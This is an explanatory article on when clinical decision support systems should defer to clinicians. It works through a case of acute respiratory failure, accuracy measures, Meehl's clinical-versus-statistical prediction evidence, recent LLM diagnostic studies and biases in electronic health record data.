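# When clinical decision support should defer to clinicians' judgement over aggregated medical data

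## What is clinical decision support, and what does deferring mean?

Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data and medical knowledge to advise a clinician about a particular patient. The advice can be a warning on a prescription, an estimate of how likely a disease is, or a suggestion for another test. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation, and the clinician makes the decision.

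Much of that knowledge comes from aggregated data, meaning medical information combined from many patients or sources, such as records, trials, registries, images and devices. Clinicians use aggregated data too, through textbooks and guidelines, but they also have the patient in front of them. Sometimes the software recommends a different treatment from the one the clinician would choose, and one has to defer to the other.

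### A patient with acute respiratory failure

A 78-year-old woman, for example, comes to hospital struggling to breathe. She has acute respiratory failure, which means her lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia (an infection of the lung), heart failure (which can make fluid back up into the lungs) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (a long-term narrowing of the airways that can suddenly get worse). The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove more fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. She may have one of these conditions, several, or none.

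Cases like hers are common and hard to diagnose. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reports more than 3 million US hospitalisations with the condition in 2017. *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly* (Ray, Birolleau and colleagues, 2006) followed 514 patients aged 65 or over through a Paris emergency department, and experts later determined their diagnoses from the full chart. Nearly half the patients had several causes of respiratory failure at once. Emergency physicians had missed a dangerous diagnosis in 20% of patients, and the first treatment was inappropriate in 32%. Of the patients treated inappropriately, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the others, although an observational study cannot show that the treatment caused the difference.

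### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of clinical decision support in wide use is the rule-based alert, an if-then statement written by a person. Haitjema (2019), in *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of a rule that blocks a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, if the patient's kidneys work poorly. When a doctor orders an antibiotic for the 78-year-old woman, a similar rule can check it against the tablets she already takes. Rules are easy to inspect, but each covers only the situation its author foresaw. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the decision trees that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added to its records. Within a year, with other quality work going on alongside, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, but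 the trees still could not handle the variety of patients the clinics saw.

A risk score adds up several findings about a patient. Ray and colleagues found five factors associated with death in hospital: high carbon dioxide in the blood, poor kidney function, a raised level of a hormone that signals strain on the heart, visible signs of failing breathing, and inappropriate initial treatment. Mortality was 5% among patients with fewer than two of these factors and 52% among those with four or more. This count shows how a score works, but it is not ready for use at the bedside. Only 27 patients had four or more factors, the researchers tested the count on the same patients in whom they had found the factors, and a doctor cannot know at the time that the treatment is inappropriate.

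A machine-learning algorithm fits a model to past cases whose answers people have already supplied, so nobody writes the rule or chooses the points. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021), in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, built such a model for patients like this one. Physicians reviewed the records of 1,618 people with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital and rated the likely causes for each person. The researchers trained the model on chest X-rays and on vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details converted into 326 yes-or-no features. For a new patient, the model produces separate probabilities for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD.

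The newest kind is the LLM adviser, which uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to read records and write diagnoses or advice. Penda's version, AI Consult, runs inside the medical record software. Whenever a clinician completes and leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red.

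Some systems combine these kinds. An alert can fire when a machine-learning model's predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and an LLM can receive a risk score as part of its input.

### The data they combine

For the 78-year-old woman, a system might use her doctors' notes, laboratory values, vital signs, X-ray and the readings from the clip on her finger, along with results from trials and registries that did not include her. Haitjema compares several of these sources. Free-text notes hold the most context but are hard for computers to process, partly because abbreviations can be ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?* suggests that LLMs may help use such notes in predictions. Structured entries such as laboratory values are easy to process, but fixed categories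 can strip out context. Trials and registries hold clean, uniform data, but they cover a narrow set of questions and under-represent women and minorities.

TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes a tool from Epic, which makes electronic health record software, that draws on 320 million de-identified patient datasets. The tool shows a clinician how common a diagnosis is among "lookalike" patients, who are medically and demographically similar to the current patient, and which treatments those patients received.

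### From MYCIN to language models in the record

Interest in computer diagnosis goes back at least to a 1959 paper by Ledley and Lusted. The first working programs date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most were expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists. *Clinical decision support system RHINA* lists several of them, including MYCIN, for bacterial infections in hospital patients, and INTERNIST-1, for internal medicine. The textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) describes how such programs fared. PUFF, which interprets breathing tests, went into service in San Francisco in 1977 and was later sold to hundreds of sites. DXplain, from 1987, linked over 4,500 clinical findings to more than 2,000 diseases and was used mainly for teaching. Most of the early diagnostic programs never got beyond research. The chapter attributes much of this to programs solving problems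 that clinicians did not think they had, or making extra work for busy people. PUFF avoided these problems because it produced a report that the testing laboratory needed anyway.

Electronic records removed some of the extra work by letting software take its data from the chart. Prescription alerts became one of the most widespread forms of decision support, and by 2017 about 40% of US hospitals had advanced decision support, according to figures cited by Sutton and colleagues. LLMs then moved into electronic records too. Penda's first version, in February 2024, ran only when the clinician pressed a button and reached only about 60% of visits; the January 2025 version runs in the background. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the Epic record at a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations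 in five months, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. In September 2026, OpenAI and Epic began letting clinicians query the record through ChatGPT, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

### Accuracy, relevance and acceptability

Suppose the screen shows a high probability of pneumonia for the 78-year-old woman and recommends antibiotics and, if she tires, a ventilator. There are three different things to judge here.

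Accuracy is whether the information is correct. The inputs can be wrong or missing. A slipped finger clip, for example, can record an oxygen level of zero. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to prompt vaccination after removal of the spleen. It relied on the patient's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list. The output can also be wrong, but the standard used to judge it can be unreliable too. When physicians in the Michigan study reviewed the same complete records, they agreed about pneumonia 78% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discharge codes combined with medication records labelled 40% of the patients as having pneumonia, while chart review found 31%.

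Relevance is whether correct information applies to this patient. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, a guide based on interviews with clinicians, points out that an AI prediction assumes the present case is similar enough to those in the training data. The Michigan researchers left patients' other illnesses out of their model because records do not reliably provide them in real time. If the woman has old lung scarring that looks like infection on an X-ray, the probability does not account for that history. It may be a good estimate for patients with her X-ray and blood results but a poor one for her.

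Acceptability is whether the patient and clinician can accept acting on the information. The patient may refuse a ventilator, even if the diagnosis is right and the survival figures apply to her, because she does not want to spend what could be her last weeks on one. Haitjema's example is an elderly cancer patient, for whom a recommendation to treat has to be weighed against the burden of treatment. A doctor may also be unwilling to withhold antibiotics at a 15% chance of pneumonia, because missing it seems far more harmful than giving an unnecessary course. Data on other patients can show what people in a similar position have tended to choose, but they cannot determine what this patient will accept.

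Clinicians do not necessarily judge all three well. The interviewees told Health Education England that clinicians' work consists largely of deciding how far to trust each piece of information and when to disregard it. The same interviewees thought bias and poor intuitions about probability could affect these decisions.

### Three meanings of deferring

Deferral means leaving a decision to a clinician, and people use the word for at least three arrangements.

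A system can defer by abstaining, which means withholding its output on a case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians simulated cases of respiratory failure with a score for each of three causes. For some causes, the words "the model defers to you" replaced the score, so a doctor might see scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia. The message gave no information about whether the patient had pneumonia, and participants had to confirm that they understood this before continuing. The experiment tested whether they then decided as they would have without the software. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and could choose which scores to hide, whereas a working system has to identify its own doubtful cases using a mathematical rule. Abstention is also deferral only if a clinician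 then takes the case, which won't happen if nobody notices that a warning was withheld.

In a second arrangement, which AI Consult uses, the system advises on every case and the clinician decides. Even a red alert only requires the clinician to read and acknowledge it, and the clinician can then override it by leaving the plan unchanged. This gives clinicians authority over every decision, but they aren't really exercising it if they accept whatever the system advises. That is a risk because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong.

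The remaining arrangement is a standing rule that reserves a class of decisions for clinicians, however reliable the software is. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* gives a modest example from August 2026. Oracle's software transcribes a clinician's dictated notes, but clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing them. A hospital could make a similar rule about starting or stopping a ventilator. An autonomous system is at the opposite extreme, since its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. Haitjema's example is the implantable defibrillator, a device in the chest that acts on its own measurements of the heart.

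All of this can happen in a single hospital admission. The software might withhold its pneumonia score, recommend diuretics that the doctor decides against, and have no part in the decision about the ventilator, because the hospital leaves that to a senior doctor and the patient. So "the system should defer" can mean several different proposals, and each needs its own evidence. How well abstention works depends on the method for identifying doubtful cases. Letting clinicians make the final decision helps only if they can tell good advice from bad, and a standing rule needs a reason to reserve a whole class of decisions for people.

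### Measuring accuracy

The usual measures of accuracy can all be calculated from one small table. About 31% of the patients studied by Jabbour and colleagues in 2021 had pneumonia. At the cut-off they chose, their combined model flagged 81% of those patients and correctly cleared 60% of the rest. For 1,000 such patients, these rates give the following counts.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
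|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags pneumonia | 251 | 276 | 527 |
| Model does not flag it | 59 | 414 | 473 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags, here 251 of 310, or 81%. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model clears, here 414 of 690, or 60%. Both are calculated from patients' true diagnoses, which the doctor does not yet know. She has only the model's output, so she needs to know how often that output is right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia, here 251 of 527, or 48%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, here 414 of 473, or 88%.

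Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. If only 10% of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 81 true flags and 360 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 18%. A system's flags can therefore be much less reliable at a hospital where the condition is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. Lowering it catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan model reached 0.79 for pneumonia. The same kind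 of table can be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity for clinicians' diagnoses. The emergency physicians in Paris had a sensitivity of 86% for pneumonia, but this cannot be compared with the model's 81% because the patients and the reference standard were different.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability have the condition. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. If every probability from a well-calibrated model were halved, the AUROC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change, but a patient shown as having a 20% chance would really have a 40% chance. Good calibration is not enough on its own either. A model that gave every patient in Michigan a 31% chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated there but would not help clinicians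 tell which patients had it.

The score that a decision support tool displays may not be a probability. For their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues rescaled the model's scores so that 50 always marked the cut-off between "unlikely" and "likely", both for COPD, which 8% of patients had, and for pneumonia, which 31% had. A COPD score of 51 meant that the model's output had just passed the cut-off, not that the patient had a 51% chance of COPD.

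## Are statistical models and AI systems more accurate than clinicians?

Researchers were comparing clinicians with formulas long before hospitals had decision support software. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and psychotherapist, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on two ways of combining facts into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person reaches a judgement by thinking the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, a formula or table fixed in advance produces the answer. The count of five risk factors from the Paris emergency department is statistical in this sense, even when a doctor adds it up on paper.

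Meehl wanted to know whether a clinician or a formula is better at combining facts once somebody has collected them. People still have to collect many of those facts, and a formula can take an interviewer's rating or a doctor's description of how a patient is breathing as an input.

### The evidence on formulas

Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. They covered outcomes such as success in training, reoffending after release from prison and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. In the conclusion of his 1954 book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl concedes that the evidence has "defects and ambiguities".

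In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. Meehl later put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, describes the formula as almost always equal or superior, and a large share of the studies were indeed close to a tie. Even a tie matters in practice, because a formula costs very little to apply and a specialist's time costs a lot.

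Two other findings from Grove and colleagues weaken the case for leaving decisions to experienced practitioners. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the patient, although one might expect trained people to have the most to offer there.

This finding may not apply as well to a hospital ward. Many of the studies come from psychology, where the outcomes are often behaviour rather than disease. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners alone, found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate. Researchers can also compare clinicians with formulas only where somebody has defined an outcome and recorded it for many people, which is the situation that suits a formula best.

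### Why simple formulas do well

A formula gives the same weight to the same facts every time. A clinician who reads the same chart on different days may reach different conclusions because she is tired or has just seen a patient whose similar symptoms turned out to be serious. This inconsistency lowers her accuracy by a calculable amount, even if she understands the illness very well.

Suppose a doctor scores several hundred patients on how likely they are to return to hospital within a month, and a researcher later records who did. The correlation between scores and outcomes measures how closely they are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the doctor always gave the same patient the same score, her scores would correlate 0.6 with the outcomes. But when she scores the same charts again weeks later, having forgotten them, her two sets of scores correlate only 0.5 with each other.

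Each score then has two parts, her settled opinion of the patient and a random deviation that depends on the day. A correlation of 0.5 between repeated scores means that her settled opinion accounts for half of the variance in her scores and the deviations account for the other half. The deviations have no connection with what happens to the patients, so they spread her scores out without making them more informative. Her actual scores correlate with her settled opinion at the square root of 0.5, which is about 0.71. Her correlation with the outcomes is therefore

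0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42

The share of the variation in outcomes that this doctor's scores account for, which is the square of the correlation, halves from 36% to 18%. A crude formula that correlated only 0.5 with the outcomes would predict them better than her scores do, even though her settled opinion is more accurate than the formula. Averaging two scores per patient, made on separate occasions, would raise her correlation to about 0.49, and averaging four would raise it to about 0.54, but few doctors have time to score patients repeatedly.

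Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, demonstrated the effect in 1970 with clinicians who had judged psychiatric patients from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Since the formula contained no medical knowledge beyond what the clinician had put into the judgements, the improvement came largely from applying that knowledge the same way each time.

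Consistency is useful only if the inputs and weights are sound. If a patient's record omits an operation, a formula that relies on the record will make the same mistake every time. A formula also cannot use a fact that its designers left out.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised this last problem and illustrated it with a well-known example. A formula predicts from a professor's age, subject and personality that there is a 90% chance he will go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, it is no longer sensible to rely on that prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the sample used to build it. A person can still take the injury into account without statistics on such cases, because she understands that a broken leg stops people from going out.

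There are medical equivalents. Imagine that a model gives the 78-year-old woman with respiratory failure a high probability of heart failure, and the ambulance crew then mentions that they pulled her out of a burning house. The Michigan model has outputs for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and none for smoke inhalation. Her doctor should obviously set the model's estimate aside. (How often clinicians really hold facts like this, which the software lacks, is a separate matter.)

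Everyone in this debate accepts that such exceptions exist, but some object that people see too many of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made this argument in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), which reviewed studies of clinicians who could see a formula's prediction and were free to depart from it. The clinicians would generally have done better by always following the formula, since their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones.

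Doctors can easily reduce accuracy by overriding a formula too often. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 800 of 1,000 patients. One doctor overrides it for 10 patients, for something like a broken leg, and is right about 9 of them. She gains 9 correct answers and loses 1, so the total rises to 808. Another doctor overrides it for 100 patients, for reasons such as a patient seeming more determined than most to recover, and is right about 40. He gains 40 and loses 60, so the total falls to 780. To at least break even, a doctor has to be right in half of the overrides. The doctor therefore has to pick out patients for whom the formula is wrong at least half the time, when it is wrong for only one in five overall.

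This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they often aren't. If missing a pneumonia does far more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, it can be worth overriding the formula's "no" even when the doctor thinks the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia. But this difference in harm is also a reason to lower the formula's cut-off for everyone.

Meehl's exception supports overriding a statistical prediction only when the doctor knows a rare fact that can be checked and has a nearly decisive effect on the prediction. A general feeling that this patient is different does not qualify, though it can feel just as convincing to the doctor at the time.

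### Language models in 2024

Each of Meehl's formulas was designed to answer one question chosen in advance. A doctor seeing a breathless patient also has to come up with the possible diagnoses, and simple formulas do not help with that. LLMs can propose diagnoses from a written case without being given a list of options, so they can be compared with doctors more broadly.

Doctors did clearly better than large language models in an early comparison on real hospital records. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 2,400 patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

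For the comparison with doctors, the researchers selected 80 of these patients, 20 with each condition. Four hospital physicians took part, three from Germany with two to four years of experience and one from the United States with 29 years. They read the same information as the models, in the same order: the history of the illness, the physical examination, laboratory results and the radiologists' descriptions of any abdominal scans. The researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, which would have given away the answer, and mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so that the doctors would not notice there were only four diagnoses to choose from. The correct answer was the main diagnosis in the hospital's discharge summary.

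The German doctors averaged 87.5% and the American doctor scored 92.5%. The five LLMs, all built on Meta's Llama 2, averaged 16 to 25 percentage points lower than the doctors. Three of the models then had to request examinations and tests themselves across all 2,400 cases, and their accuracy fell further. The best of the three dropped from 67.8% to 54.9%. Hager and colleagues did not give the doctors this harder task, so the doctors' accuracy on it is unknown.

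Some of the models' errors were very basic. When the researchers supplied a laboratory result with its normal range and asked whether the result was low, normal or high, the best model recognised only 70% of the low results. Changing the order of the same information shifted one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. The consistency argument for formulas therefore does not automatically apply to LLMs, because a risk score gives the same total in whatever order the doctor enters the items, while these models could change their diagnosis because the scan came before the blood test.

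The study is weak evidence of how the strongest models of its time would have done. The agreement covering the records prohibited sending them to outside companies, so Hager and colleagues could use only models they could download and run themselves. On a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Llama 2 scored about 58%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 90%. The comparison also left out other causes of abdominal pain and anything a doctor might learn by examining the patient in person.

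### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

Newer models have reversed the result. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 series, which works through intermediate reasoning before answering. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title.

The most relevant of their six experiments used real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the same Boston hospital. The researchers randomly selected 80 patients who had come to the emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They could not retrieve one patient's data, so the preprint covers 79. They took the text in each patient's record at triage (when a nurse first assessed how urgent the case was), after the emergency physician's assessment,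 and on admission. The o1 model and two board-certified internal medicine physicians each read this text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Neither physician met the patients or saw their scans.

Two other internal medicine physicians, both among the paper's authors, set the correct answers. They read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, after software had put all the lists into the same format. The disguise worked well, since both graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists when they had to guess the source. A list counted as successful if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The preprint gives these success rates:

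| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published version covers 76 patients. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, its triage figures are 67.1% (51 patients) for o1 and 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians. In this sample, o1 led the better physician by only nine patients. At admission, in the preprint, it led the better physician by only three patients out of 79.

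The text given to the model also contained a good deal of other clinicians' thinking. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the emergency physician's reasoning and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. The two physicians compared with the model had these notes too, so the comparison was fair. But the 79.7% at admission measures how well o1 does after several clinicians have questioned and examined the patient and written down what they think is wrong, so it doesn't show how well o1 would do without their work.

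Listing five possible diagnoses is also different from making an emergency decision. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency physicians often have to decide how urgently to treat someone, what to do immediately and whether to admit them, and that the exact diagnosis may matter less. The scoring rewarded a list for containing the right answer and took nothing off for wrong suggestions, although in practice each of those could lead to another test. The sample included no patients who went home from the emergency department. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms without this showing in the average.

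The other five experiments used written cases, and their results were mixed, although the preprint claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The largest difference was in management (deciding what to do next for a patient), where the model's median score on five cases was 86%, against 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. A panel of 25 expert physicians had helped to develop the marking scheme, and the physicians' scores came from an earlier study of the same cases. On six diagnostic cases, the model's median was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model also did not include significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses than the physicians did. These are the dangerous possibilities that a doctor must consider at triage, and for a patient who might have one of them, this result matters more than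 the overall average.

Brodeur and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had memorised its answers. In one experiment, they gave it 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the cases published before its training ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance, so memorisation probably doesn't explain much of the performance, although a test of this size could not detect a small effect. The model is less likely to have seen the emergency department records during training, because they came from the hospital's private files.

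### A system that orders its own tests

In both of these comparisons, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, left those decisions to their system, MIRA. MIRA is an agent, meaning an LLM that can act through software tools as well as write answers. It ran inside a simulated hospital record system, where it could interview a patient, order tests, read the results, prescribe drugs and decide whether to admit the patient.

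For the simulation, the team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases covering eight diagnoses. According to Nature Asia, a second AI played the patient and answered questions by chat, using the history that clinicians had documented at the time. MIRA and the physicians used the same eleven tools, which allowed over 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). The physicians could therefore see anything they asked for, if it was in the old record. The reference diagnoses also came from those records, so the original hospital's doctors in effect supplied the answers.

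Ten physicians from internal medicine, radiology and cancer care worked on 311 of the cases. MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8% and the physicians' was 78.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. That is a difference of about 30 correct diagnoses.

Xing raised two problems with this figure in comments to the UK's Science Media Centre, reproduced in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the physicians did, so some of its advantage may come from having more information rather than using it better. The extra tests are also free in a simulation, but in a hospital they cost money, take time, and produce some false alarms that lead to more tests. A fairer comparison would limit both sides to the same number of tests or count the cost of each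 one.

MIRA's lead over the physicians came mostly from diseases that have a clear test result, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Both were least accurate, and the gap between them was smallest, for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit. The overall lead of almost ten points is therefore a poor guide to how much better the system would do for a patient like the 78-year-old woman, who may well have pneumonia.

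MIRA's cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess that Hager and colleagues had also used. Midhun Parakkal Unni, also at Sheffield, told the UK centre that the underlying models might have been trained on published papers based on this database, which could have helped them. The shared source still makes the reversal since 2024 easier to interpret. Llama 2 did worse than doctors on records from this database, while MIRA, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, outperformed them. Better models are the most likely main reason, but the two studies also differed in their diagnoses, tools and physicians, so the change in scores is not a precise measure of progress. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, two months after Hager and colleagues published their paper, and according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*,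 MIRA's base models were already outdated when its results appeared. A current model might well have a bigger lead on the same cases.

The evidence is narrow in ways that newer models would not fix. Hager and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues in their emergency department experiment, and Ferber and colleagues all used patients from one teaching hospital in Boston, and the doctors in all three studies worked from text without examining anyone. None of the three tested doctors working with the system under study, which is a separate question from whether the system outperforms them. No patient was treated on the basis of the answers, so higher scores have not yet been shown to lead to better recoveries. Ferber and colleagues call for studies that follow real patients forward in time.

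AMIE, a conversational system from Google described in *Nature* alongside MIRA, may be an example of how results can change outside a simulation. Over 100 simulated cases, each with several visits, AMIE matched or exceeded 21 primary care physicians on treatment accuracy, choice of tests and adherence to guidelines. Actors played the patients and communicated only by text. But Xing pointed to an earlier study by the same group, in which AMIE dealt with real patients and the doctors' care plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

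## Are aggregated medical data accurate, and do they apply to this patient?

The Boston studies gave doctors and models the same hospital records and mostly treated those records as true. Before acting on such information, somebody also has to judge whether it is correct and whether it applies to the patient. *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006) listed too little attention to the quality of clinical data among the reasons many decision support systems had failed. Hospitals have far more data now, so random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but more data does not correct errors that mostly go in the same direction.

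### From the bedside to the database

A nurse clips an oxygen sensor to the 78-year-old woman's finger and gets a reading of 91%. That is a little low if she is breathing ordinary air and much more worrying if she is on an oxygen mask, but the reading and the mask may be recorded in different places. The nurse may also type 19 instead of 91, or enter the reading in another patient's chart. A colleague on the ward can look at the woman and notice that the number makes no sense, but nobody can check it against her months later, when a program copies it into a table with thousands of others.

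Recorded diagnoses can mislead in other ways. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that a diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, when the patient may already have had the disease for years. The choice of code may depend more on what an insurer will pay for than on why the patient came. They cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained on records from before and after such a change could treat the extra diagnoses as a rise in illness.

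Doctors also copy text from old notes into new ones. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 100 million notes from one US health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. If one doctor writes "history of heart failure" by mistake, the phrase may appear in twenty later notes. Software that counts mentions would treat this as strong evidence, although every mention comes from one error.

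Missing values cause trouble when a database has no clear way to represent them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of zero. No recorded rate fell between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered zero for every rate that was normal or unmeasured. A doctor would know that a zero in a living patient's chart isn't a real heart rate, but an algorithm treats it as one unless it is programmed to handle it differently.

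Patients with plenty of data tend to be sicker, so building a model only from their records would skew it towards people who were already very ill. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

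Combining sources can fill some gaps if somebody matches the patients correctly. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, note that many people use several hospitals, so any one hospital's records can lack critical events. Missing deaths are especially important, since a patient who dies at home may look in the hospital's data like one who stopped coming. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared a database of patients with advanced lung cancer against a more complete source of death dates. The missing deaths made median survival on one common type of chemotherapy look about half a month too long. In a simulation where the database captured only 63% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months, which is large for a prognosis in advanced lung cancer.

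A small number of wrong records can have a large effect. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared a simple automated search with a set of pneumonia cases that reviewers had already checked by hand. The search came close to matching the checked set, but its errors on a minority of cases shifted the mortality substantially. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die, mortality is 10%. If a search wrongly adds 50 patients who were dying of something else, and 40 of them die, mortality rises to 13.3%, although fewer than one record in twenty is wrong.

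### What the timing of a test reveals

Even if every entry were correct, a model could learn misleading patterns from the data. Agniel and colleagues showed this with laboratory tests from 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–06. They compared models that predicted whether each patient would be alive three years later. One set of models used a test's results, along with the patient's age, sex and race. Another set ignored the results and used information about the orders, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, the results or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the results did.

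Medical data reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' health. One example is the white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, survival was higher even when the count was abnormal: 91.4% with a high count and 93.0% with a low one. Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, so a test ordered then is a sign that somebody was worried about the patient.

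A model can make good use of this information, but it is partly predicting from the doctor's suspicion. That may be fine for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need, but it is less useful to the doctor who ordered the test, since she already knew she was worried. The prediction also depends on local routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes hospitals that collect blood from inpatients early every morning so that results are ready for the ward round. An early test means much less there than in a clinic that rarely tests at night. The same review cites researchers who attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm came from testing sicker patients more often.

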